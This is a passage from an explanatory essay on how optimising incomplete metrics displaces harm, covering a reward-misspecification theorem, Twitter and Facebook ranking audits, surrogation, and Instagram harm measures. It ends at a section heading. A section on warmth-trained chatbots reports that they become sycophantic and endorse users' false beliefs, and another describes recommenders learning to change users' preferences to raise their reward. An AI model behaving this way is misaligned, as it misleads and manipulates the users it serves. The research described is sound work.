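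*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much damage an incomplete reward can do. Let $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$ describe the world by $L$ attributes that people care about, and let utility $U(s)$ rise with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states with $F(s) \le 0$ are possible. $F$ also rises with every attribute, so once resources run out, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The reward rises with $J < L$ of the attributes and ignores the rest. The optimiser keeps increasing the reward until it gets as close as possible to the maximum.

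If such a system converges, every attribute left out of the reward ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimiser could earn more reward by lowering one of these attributes further and using the freed resources to raise an attribute included in the reward.

This need not be a disaster if the lowest values are tolerable. The main theorem concerns cases where they aren't. For any level of utility, however low, optimisation ends below it if some ignored attribute can fall far enough. The reason is that, among the states where people are at least that well off, one has the highest reward. Lowering the ignored attribute slightly from there and raising a counted one gives a higher reward than any of those states, so an optimiser that reaches the maximum must end with utility below that level.

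The proof assumes that the acceptable states at every utility level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad for people. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because each further gain in a counted attribute is worth less compared with the resources it takes from the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the condition fails, some incomplete reward can be pushed to its limit without utility staying below a chosen level.

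Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and quality, the two easiest to measure. The table works through this example from an invented starting point, with a minimum of zero for each attribute.

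| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Full optimisation | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Users are better off than at the start until the reward reaches 14. Over roughly the last 1% of the gain in reward, utility falls from 16 to 14.14, because by then a tiny increase in revenue and quality requires a large loss of diversity and well-being.

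### What the theorem's remedies require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that some changes to the set-up avoid this result. If the optimiser has to leave every ignored attribute unchanged, and the reward for the counted attributes matches their value to people, then any gain in reward is an equal gain in utility. Keeping the ignored attributes unchanged is hard when nobody can list them, and it can rule out useful trade-offs. In the table's example, the feed uses all its resources at the start, so holding diversity and well-being at 7 would prevent any improvement.

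Another remedy is to change the reward as circumstances change. This cannot help if the optimiser may destroy an ignored attribute for almost no gain, in which case the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. But suppose it never wastes resources. Designers should then reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, defined as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial F/\partial s_i}$$

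Sensitivity is the extra utility from an attribute per unit of resources spent on it. For small enough changes, a higher reward then guarantees higher utility. At the start of the example, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being. The company was therefore right to reward revenue and quality at first, and went wrong only by keeping that reward after all four attributes had reached 5.

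Combining the two remedies gives the strongest guarantee. If designers repeatedly reward only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the optimiser holds the others constant, utility converges to its maximum.

To change the reward at the right time, though, designers need to track the attributes it leaves out, and the system must change slowly enough for them to react. This is a good reason to keep an oversight metric for something that isn't in the reward. The company could use a survey of community well-being to decide when to stop rewarding revenue, even if the survey is too slow or too expensive to use in training.

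Real systems break several of the theorem's assumptions, often in ways that make displacement milder. Companies usually stop well short of the maximum and change their rewards often. Many systems also waste resources, so some changes, such as fixing videos that stall, improve everything at once. The theorem assumes that $F$ rises with every attribute, so more civility always leaves less room for the others, but a civil community might need fewer moderators and leave more money for everything else. Ignored attributes may also not fall very far, because users who are unhappy enough will leave and reduce the watch time that the reward counts.

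The theorem also assumes that the reward measures the counted attributes perfectly, so any gaming of those measurements adds to the harm it predicts. The remedies assume that designers know how much people value each attribute, which a company can only estimate.

### What users liked on Twitter

An audit of Twitter, now X, is a real case similar to the civility example. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 users in the United States for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent on a tweet. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered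 questions about each, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

The tweets that Twitter's ranking selected were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents than the chronological tweets, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading them.

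Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones overall (0.06 standard deviations) but liked the ranked political tweets less (−0.18). They did not want to see 22% of the ranked political tweets, compared with 16% of the chronological ones. One possible reason is that people reply to posts they object to. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests that Democrats on X challenge posts that conflict with their values, and that the algorithm treats their replies as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts. The paper's data fit this explanation, but nobody has tested the cause directly.

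If engagement is a poor guide to what users want, a company might instead rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing the ten tweets each user rated highest out of roughly twenty. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those Twitter's ranking chose, which is much of what supporters of the added measure hope for.

However, most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 33% of political tweets, almost the same as the 34% under Twitter's ranking. Users also saw fewer tweets from their political opponents, which might strengthen echo chambers, where people mostly meet views they already hold. The readers' satisfaction was real, but some of the harm fell on people whom their answers don't represent. The same happens in the civility example, where each user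 is happy to see others mocked.

Milli and colleagues then tried measuring civility as well. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and subtracted half a point if it attacked a political side. Because half a point is smaller than the gap between ratings, the deduction only decided between tweets the user rated equally. Attacks on the other side fell to 17% of political tweets, and the new ranking did not favour the user's own side. The average rating was 0.90, compared with 0.89 without the deduction.

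The feed became more civil without reducing satisfaction because there were more tweets users wanted than places to show them. Users wanted more of nearly two-thirds of the tweets, which left about 13 for ten places, so the ranking could leave out hostile ones without including anything the user liked less. The theorem's trade-offs begin only when there is no such surplus.

The test was small and exploratory. Half the tweets came from Twitter's own ranking, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. The test also used people's actual answers. A platform would have to predict those answers for millions of posts, and the predictions might fail once it optimises for them. The simulated rankings can't show whether people would have used Twitter less.

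Field experiments provide some evidence on this last point. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), a browser extension changed how much hostile political content people saw. Seeing less of it reduced their dislike of political opponents, and seeing more increased it. Milli and colleagues cite work by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving such posts down Twitter feeds did not reduce liking or sharing.

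Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes another experiment, which compared three feeds over two months and about 20 million posts. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second was chronological. The third favoured constructive posts and ranked down the most prolific posters and posts likely to be toxic. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts, and people said in weekly surveys that they enjoyed the platform as much as before.

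### Warmer chatbots that make more mistakes

Experiments with chatbots show clearer displacement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models from 2024 to imitate warmer versions of real chatbot answers. The rewritten answers were meant to keep the same content. Human raters confirmed that the trained models seemed warmer, so the gain in warmth was not gaming.

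The warm models also made more mistakes. Their error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' across four sets of questions, on medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The gap was 11 points when users added a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 11.9 points when users expressed sadness.

A company that tracked only warmth, knowledge, mathematics and refusals could easily have missed this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.

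Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether any retraining would have had the same effect. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone probably wasn't the cause. The warm models' shorter answers probably weren't either, since adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. A likely explanation is that warm people often avoid contradicting others in the human writing these models learned from. Warmth and accuracy would then be substitutes, at least when the user is wrong. These models were trained to imitate warm answers, and a reward that counted only warmth might push a model further in the same direction.

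Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, looked for displacement between kinds of social bias. They tried to reduce bias about gender, race, religion or profession in ten language models, using four methods that edit a model, alter its internal activations or change its instructions. After each of the 160 attempts, they measured all four kinds of bias with a score that combines coherence and fairness:

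$$\text{score} = \text{coherence} \times \frac{\min(S,\ 100 - S)}{50}$$

Here $S$ is the percentage of cases in which the model assigns a higher probability to a stereotype than to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. A model with a coherence of 90 and an $S$ of 60 scores 72. If an edit brings $S$ to 50 but lowers coherence to 70, the score falls to 70, even though the bias has gone.

The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of attempts, while scores for the other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of checks. These figures are weaker evidence that harm moved from one bias to another than they appear. Many attempts failed to improve the score they targeted, and those aimed at bias about professions lowered even the score for professions by 3.2 points on average. Such methods damage the model generally. The test for religion had only 78 examples, so its results are noisy.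 Still, some attempts did reduce one bias and increase another, while others reduced a second bias as well. Chand and colleagues attribute this to overlap in how the models represent the groups, which would make a change to one affect the others.

### Does adding metrics only move harm around?

The theorem concerns a fixed reward optimised to its limit, so it doesn't show that every added metric just pushes harm somewhere else. In its recommender example, adding a metric helps. With revenue and quality in the reward, full optimisation ends at a utility of 14.1. If the company adds diversity, each of the three counted attributes ends at 5.8, and utility is 17.3. This is above the starting value of 16, although well-being still falls to zero. The gain would disappear if well-being could fall much further and every drop freed more resources, so the benefit of adding a metric depends on which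 attribute stays out of the reward and how bad it can get.

Moving a loss from one outcome to another can also be worthwhile. In the civility example, giving up watch time for satisfaction leaves users with a net gain of 1. Users also gain overall when a chatbot becomes slightly less pleasant but much more accurate. It matters how much people lose relative to what they gain, and whether anyone measures the loss.

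The experiments support the same conclusion. In Milli and colleagues' simulation, subtracting half a point for hostility halved attacks on the other side without lowering users' ratings. In the medical task from the monitor experiments, Wong and colleagues' improved judge greatly reduced flattery with no loss of performance. The warm chatbots are a counterexample, but their result suggests measuring accuracy next when the user is sad or mistaken.

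No experiment can measure everything, so harm in these experiments may have moved somewhere the researchers didn't look. It is more useful to work out what a particular metric is likely to harm, and then measure that. Milli and colleagues' hostility deduction, for example, might penalise legitimate criticism. Their survey counted a tweet as hostile if it expressed "anger, frustration, or hostility" towards a person or group on one political side, which would include a reasonable complaint about a politician. A platform that used this measure should therefore track how many such complaints it pushes down the feed.

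## How people's responses change what the metric measures

Milli and colleagues' simulated feeds could include only tweets that people had already written. Once a platform ranks posts by a new measure, writers can see what spreads and produce more of it. Readers change too, because what they see in a feed affects what they come to like. Either response can change what a metric measures, even if it was accurate when the company added it.

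Suppose a platform wants to encourage friendly conversation, so it counts the posts that attract many comments. Each day people publish 100 posts that start friendly conversations, and 60 of them attract many comments. They also publish 50 provocations, and 40 of those attract many comments. So 60% of the posts with many comments are friendly ones.

The platform now promotes heavily commented posts, and publishers have responded by writing 200 provocations a day, of which 160 attract many comments. The metric has more than doubled, from 100 heavily commented posts to 220, without any faked comments. The number of friendly conversations has not risen, and they now make up only 27% of heavily commented posts. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the failure is partly adversarial, because publishers have their own aims, and partly causal, because the platform's ranking changed which posts exist.

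### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made a change of this kind in 2018. Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that it would favour posts that people were likely to discuss with their friends, and would show less from publishers and businesses. He added that Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting, so the company had foreseen the crudest way of exploiting the change.

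Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz that drew on internal documents, describes two motives for adopting it. In public, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that interacting with people was better for well-being than passively watching videos. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Inside the company, staff also feared that users might eventually leave, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017.

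MSI was a target from the start. In the announcement, Zuckerberg wrote, "I'm changing the goal I give our product teams" (Fortune, 2018). In Gilbert and colleagues' terms, MSI was a performance metric, not an oversight metric that became a target. The oversight metric was a series of surveys in which Facebook asked users about the quality of their feeds.

Under the formula, a like earned 1 point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare with no added text earned 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and a comment generally needed at least five different words to qualify. Hagey and Horwitz list a reply to an event invitation at 30 points, while Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same collection of documents, gives 15. Facebook then reduced the total for weaker relationships, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

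With these weights, a friend's holiday photo that gets 40 likes and two long comments scores 100, if interactions between friends count in full. A political post with 5 likes, 10 angry reactions and 30 long comments from quarrelling strangers scores 955 before the formula's 70% discount for strangers and about 287 after it, almost three times the photo's score.

Staff chose the weights in a little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback felt meaningful, and found that who responded mattered more than how. They also gave some posts a few extra likes or comments to estimate how much more people would post afterwards. The weights therefore partly reflected what keeps people posting, which served the engagement motive at least as well as the well-being one. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, told Metz that the work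 looked limited because the document did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. The formula gave long comments the same number of points whether they were insulting or supportive.

### What improved and what got worse

The change achieved part of its purpose. Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using the platform each day. Users found material from close connections more meaningful than material from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, whereas Metz reports that people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. Both may be true, since the News Feed is only one part of Facebook. In India, however, MSI reduced the number of people using Facebook daily on Android phones, and by the end of September 2018 the company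 had chosen 11 countries where it balanced MSI with more video.

During the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users about their feeds, and many said the quality had declined. The meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric could not detect this problem.

That autumn, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a BuzzFeed list that made fun of white people. The list had attracted 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles on animals and self-care struggled. "MSI ranking isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions," Peretti wrote. BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, because its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But in November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when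 the comments on them were more negative. The researcher then checked 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

Political parties described the clearest adaptation. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents earned the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed policy positions to do better on Facebook.

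The 80% figure is the team's own estimate, and the researchers did not name the party. Dominik Batorski, of the analytics firm Sotrender, checked Polish parties' official pages for a Washington Post story that Stars and Stripes (2021) reprinted. He found that a mix of positive and negative posts did well before 2018, and that negative posts were more likely to get many shares afterwards. But Civic Platform, one of the two main parties, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections. Its rival, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis left out the unofficial pages where much of the fighting happened, so it doesn't disprove the team's estimate, but it suggests that the incentive was one influence among several.

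A study of local party pages in the United States compared engagement on Facebook and Twitter. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, engagement with Republican pages had risen markedly on Facebook by autumn 2018 but not on Twitter. A general surge of Republican enthusiasm would probably have raised engagement on both platforms. The researchers still say they cannot establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

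People also gamed the metric directly. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that people often left comments of just "yes" or a full stop to push a post up the feed, and that such a comment was worth 15 likes until Facebook changed its rules in 2020. Software can easily recognise these empty comments, but it is much harder to discount a provocative post that attracts sincere ones.

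### Fixes that had to protect the metric

One component of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if Facebook expected people further along a chain of reshares to comment on it or share it again. Staff had found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In tests, weakening this component for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

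The integrity team, which works on content quality, wanted to extend the change to all posts, partly because Facebook's software failed to recognise many civic posts in high-risk countries. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, presented the idea to Zuckerberg. She reported that he was open to a test but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

MSI was now serving as a guardrail metric for changes meant to reduce harm. It was badly suited to that job because the better a change worked, the more likely the guardrail was to block it. For example, if quarrels supply 10% of a platform's MSI, a fix that stops them and changes nothing else lowers MSI by 10%, and a guardrail that allows a drop of at most 1% would block it.

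Some fixes had no such drawback. Facebook's researchers found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. The company had already cut the value of every emoji reaction from 5 points to 4, and in 2020 it cut the value to 1.5, then gave the angry reaction no points. Merrill and Oremus report that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before. There were only 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at 5 points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three sources, which may explain why giving them no points did not reduce activity.

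Demotions were less reliable. When Facebook's software classified a post as harmful, it could halve the post's score. The average post scored a few hundred, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that a few posts scored as much as a billion, and half of that was still enough to reach the top of any feed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed this heavy-tail problem, and a cap on scores would have addressed it more directly than a percentage cut.

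Facebook disputed the wider charge. In CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report*, policy communications director Lena Pietsch said that Facebook intended the change to encourage conversations between family and friends, and that research shows these are better for well-being. She added that polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed and was falling in some countries where Facebook use had increased. Another spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the integrity team existed to limit this.

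Pietsch's argument answers the claim that Facebook caused political division. Facebook's own data scientists had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded angry posts and that publishers and parties responded. Backstrom's remark comes close to accepting this narrower claim. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. It later made news in general less visible, as *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) found using more than five million posts from 40 news organisations.

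### Surrogation

Although the metric was meant to represent well-being, steps to improve well-being were no longer allowed to lower it. One possible reason is surrogation, in which people come to treat a metric as if it were the goal it represents. For instance, a manager responsible for customer satisfaction may begin to think that the survey score is customer satisfaction.

The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler coined the term "surrogation". In their experiments, managers treated a measure as if it were the strategy itself, even when maximising the measure worked against the strategy. Paying managers according to the measure made this worse. Managers still made the mistake when the researchers removed this pay, or when chasing the measure lost them money, so greed alone cannot explain it. Pay had less effect when it was based on several measures or when managers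 helped to choose the strategy.

In later experiments, Paul Black and colleagues found that surrogation can occur when managers merely receive a measure, with no pay attached to it. This is more worrying for oversight metrics, because a dashboard alone could change what staff think they are trying to achieve. In the video app, engineers who see the number of reports every morning may start to equate fewer reports with a safer app, and stop asking about viewers who are upset but never press the button.

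It is hard to tell whether Facebook's leaders made this mistake. Their refusal to accept lower MSI in exchange for less misinformation is consistent with surrogation, but they may also have known the difference between the metric and the goal and wanted the engagement. Some staff clearly knew the difference. One memo compared outrage to fast food, whose short-term value does not justify its long-term harm. The distinction affects the remedy, because survey results that contradict the metric can correct a manager's confusion but will not change the mind of a manager who prefers engagement.

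### Why a test on users can miss the response of publishers

Facebook tried three strengths of MSI on a subset of users before launch. A test like this measures how the new ranking performs on posts written for the old one. A newspaper gains almost nothing by writing for the new ranking if only 1% of its readers have it, but it gains a great deal after a full launch. The angrier posts that publishers then write also reach any users whom the company keeps on the old ranking for comparison, so the difference between the groups understates the harm.

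In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) similarly argues that academic experiments that change individual people's feeds may find little persuasion even while everyone who posts learns from the ranking what spreads.

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated writers competing for a high place in a language model's ranking, as websites now do to appear in chatbots' answers. It covered six areas, including shopping, news and web search, with 20 queries in each. In every round, software compared the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length and number of citations, and found the five that best separated the two groups. A second model then rewrote about 29% of the lower-ranked documents to resemble the top ones, and a third model judged quality.

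At the start, documents that resembled the winners were slightly better than others. After 20 rounds, this relationship had weakened in all six areas. The correlation fell by 0.07 on average, and from 0.20 to 0.10 for web pages. In a control experiment on three areas, the second model rewrote documents towards randomly chosen features instead. The correlation hardly changed in two areas and fell by 0.04 in the third, news, where adapting to the ranking had lowered it by 0.10. Rewriting alone therefore doesn't explain most of the decline.

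The ranking became a worse guide to quality, but the quality of the documents did not steadily fall, and in shopping it rose. Real publishers may do more damage, since the rewriting model had instructions to preserve factual claims and invent nothing. But the simulated writers could see what the ranking favoured more clearly than most publishers can, and the ranking never changed in response to them.

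### How satisfaction can rise because tastes changed

Readers and viewers can also change in response to a system, and the system can score higher as a result. Suppose the video app asks a viewer to rate each clip out of 10. She gives documentaries 7 and angry rants 5. But watching one rant makes her like them more, and she rates the next one 10.

| Plan | First clip | Second clip | Total | Total by her original tastes |
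|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two documentaries | 7 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Two rants | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

A system that considers only the next clip shows her documentaries. One that adds up both ratings shows her rants. With a discount factor $\gamma$ on the second rating, rants win when

$$5 + 10\gamma > 7 + 7\gamma$$

or in other words when $\gamma$ is above two-thirds. The 10 is an honest rating, since she really does enjoy the second rant. Whether she is better off depends on which of her tastes should count, and a survey cannot settle that, because it only asks the person she has become. The figures would be the same if the first clip had introduced her to opera, and most people would then call the change an education.

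An average can also rise because the audience changes. If 60 viewers rate the app 5 and 40 rate it 9, the average is 6.6. If half of the less satisfied viewers leave, the average rises to about 7.3, although nobody is happier.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call both effects auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by modelling its users better or by making them easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues studied when a learning algorithm would find the second way.

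In Krueger and colleagues' simplest reinforcement learning test, an agent can cooperate with its future self by giving up half a point now to gain a full point at the next step. An agent trained only for immediate reward should never cooperate, and under ordinary training agents almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, a second layer of learning that runs many copies of the agent and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. The reward was the same and each agent still trained only for immediate reward, but the outer layer favoured copies whose earlier cooperation was now raising their reward.

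A company that tests several versions of a feed and keeps the one with the highest score adds a similar outer layer of selection. This qualifies Gilbert and colleagues' argument that contextual bandits cannot plan to manipulate a viewer over weeks. The algorithm alone may be unable to do so, but if the tests last long enough for viewers' tastes to change, the company could end up keeping the version that changes those tastes in the way that most raises the score.

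### Simulated news readers

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that only had to predict which article a reader would click. Whenever it showed one type of reader an article at the top of the page, readers of that type became more interested in the article's topic. Readers also used the service more if the top article interested them and less if it didn't.

Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests change faster and further, and the mix of readers change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. Population-based training produced more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below 60%. This suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the opportunity to change their audience.

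A remedy called context swapping keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the environment so that it cannot benefit from changes it has caused. In the video app, this would mean rotating versions of the feed among separate groups of viewers. Context swapping nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well for the news recommender.

Another approach is to penalise the change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues argued in 2022 that recommendations which shift preferences may amount to manipulation, and proposed algorithms to avoid it, as Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*. In the example with rants, the viewer's rating for them rises by 5 points. Subtracting $\mu$ from the reward for each point of change makes the second plan worth $15 - 5\mu$, so the system returns to documentaries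 once $\mu$ exceeds 0.2.

It is hard to decide which changes to penalise. Penalising any departure from people's original tastes would also stop the app from introducing them to opera. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from giving it an incentive to keep them the same. They often prefer the former, since people also change their minds in response to good arguments. A company could instead penalise only changes beyond those that would have happened under some acceptable feed, but it would have to estimate that baseline.

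### When a harm penalty has no effect

Chee and colleagues show that ignoring changes in taste can make a harm metric useless even when it is part of the reward. In their model, a platform recommends only harmless items. A user either clicks on one or goes elsewhere and picks something from everything that exists, including harmful material. Let $p$ be the chance of a click and $h$ the chance that someone who goes elsewhere picks something harmful. The chance of harm is then $(1-p)h$. If the platform subtracts $\lambda$ times that chance from its click rate, its objective is

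$$p - \lambda(1-p)h = (1 + \lambda h)\,p - \lambda h$$

If tastes are fixed, $h$ does not depend on what the platform recommends. The objective then rises with $p$ whatever the value of the harm penalty $\lambda$, so the best policy is always to recommend the items most likely to get a click.

Once tastes respond to what people watch, $h$ depends on the recommendations too. In an invented example, thrillers get a click 80% of the time and comedies 75%. Thrillers gradually give viewers a taste for extreme violence, so $h$ settles at 0.4, compared with 0.2 for comedies. The long-run chance of harm is 8% with thrillers and 5% with comedies. Comedies are better if $\lambda$ is above about 1.7, but a platform that assumes the same $h$ for both will always choose thrillers.

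Chee and colleagues tested how much this could matter using ratings of 100 films in each of five genres. They treated a film as harmful if it had IMDb's worst parental rating for violence, drugs or any of three other categories. A policy that took changing tastes into account did better than one that treated tastes as fixed. For action films, it lowered the chance of a harmful choice from 7.1% to 5.5% and raised the chance of a click from 77.8% to 81.0%. It led viewers towards films they would enjoy that had little in common with the harmful ones.

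Viewers' initial tastes came from real ratings, but Chee and colleagues chose how strongly each film would change those tastes. The advantage shrank as they kept viewers closer to their original tastes.

### Evidence from real users

A system can benefit from changing its users only if its recommendations do change them and its training or selection rewards it for doing so. The simulations are good evidence that some algorithms will exploit this opportunity when it exists. They can't tell us how strongly real feeds change people, because the researchers built an assumed effect into each simulation.

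Experiments on real users can measure how feeds affect people, and their results are mixed. During the 2020 US election, researchers changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of people who had agreed to take part. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, the changes greatly affected what people saw and how much they engaged, but did not notably affect their political attitudes over three months. Clementson cites a 2026 experiment on X in which the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological feed. The earlier experiment on partisan animosity also changed how people felt about their opponents.

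The absence of an effect in 2020 doesn't rule out slower change. In the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, project leaders Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker say they don't know why no effect appeared. They suggest that three months may have been too short, or that people had already lived with these platforms for years. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) add that Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The study was therefore partly comparing against an unusually cautious feed.

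Political attitudes also differ from the tastes that a recommender exploits. Someone can develop a habit of watching angry clips without changing their vote. And if a feed does change people, that could be a side effect of showing them popular posts rather than something that training favoured because it raised the reward. To separate these explanations, a company could randomly assign users to versions that optimise the same reward over a day or over several months, and regularly ask everyone to rate the same set of clips, including some that their feeds would never show them. If tastes changed more under the longer horizon, and in directions that raised the reward, that would be much stronger evidence that training favoured the change than any of the simulations provide.

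## Harms that fall outside the metric's definition or vanish in its average

A slow change in people's tastes is hard to detect with any metric, but companies also miss current harms that users could describe if asked. Sometimes the metric's definition leaves the harm out, and sometimes it includes the harm but so few people suffer it that the average hardly moves. Instagram is the best-documented case of the first problem, because its owner, Meta, measured harm in two ways and got very different results.

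### Two ways to count harm on Instagram

Meta publicly reports prevalence, the share of content views that go to content that breaks the platform's written rules. A company can estimate prevalence by having reviewers check a random sample of views against the rules. In March 2026, Instagram's director of data science told a New Mexico jury that such content made up 0.35% of what teenagers saw on the platform, as Dinzeo reports in *Meta says harmful content rare on Instagram* (2026).

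Meta's internal measure was a 2021 survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). It asked users what had happened to them on Instagram in the previous seven days. The survey went out on 30 June and researchers then weighted the answers, according to a project schedule that the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, sent to regulators. Particle's *Meta Presses Key Witness Over Teen Harm Research* reports a sample of nearly 238,000 users.

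| | Prevalence | BEEF |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Views of content that breaks the rules | People who report a bad experience |
| Denominator | All content views | Users who answered the survey |
| Sample | Views | Users |
| Who decides what is harmful | The company, through its rules | The user |

Jurors asked why teenagers still saw harmful content if it was so rare. Part of the answer is the denominator. If rule-breaking views were scattered at random, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ views would be

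$$1 - (1 - 0.0035)^n$$

If 0.35% of views break the rules and these are spread at random, a teenager who sees 200 posts in a week has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one that breaks them, and one who sees 1,000 has a 97% chance. A prevalence of 0.35% could therefore mean that most teenagers see rule-breaking content every week. It could also mean that 35% of views break the rules in the feeds of 1% of teenagers, while everyone else sees none.

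The definition leaves out even more harm. Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives about the gap between the two measures. His email, which appears in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* from Senator Blumenthal's office, describes a video about cars that his 16-year-old daughter posted and a comment on it that read "Get back to the kitchen." The comment upset her deeply but was far from breaking a rule, so it would add nothing to prevalence however many people saw it.

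In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Bejar (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that well over 90% of the problems people reported to Facebook before 2015 did not technically break its policies. In half of the experiences that teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider. For example, a reviewer applying a rulebook does not know the history that may make a joke about someone's weight cruel.

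Other harms don't involve a post that breaks the rules. The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites a 2022 Meta presentation in which 7.4% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week did so late enough at night that they probably lost sleep. Every video they watched could have been within the rules. The court also cites a 2019 internal test in which teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sexual purposes. Such a recommendation can lead to serious harm even if the teenager's profile contains only holiday photos.

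### From a million users to a hundred removals

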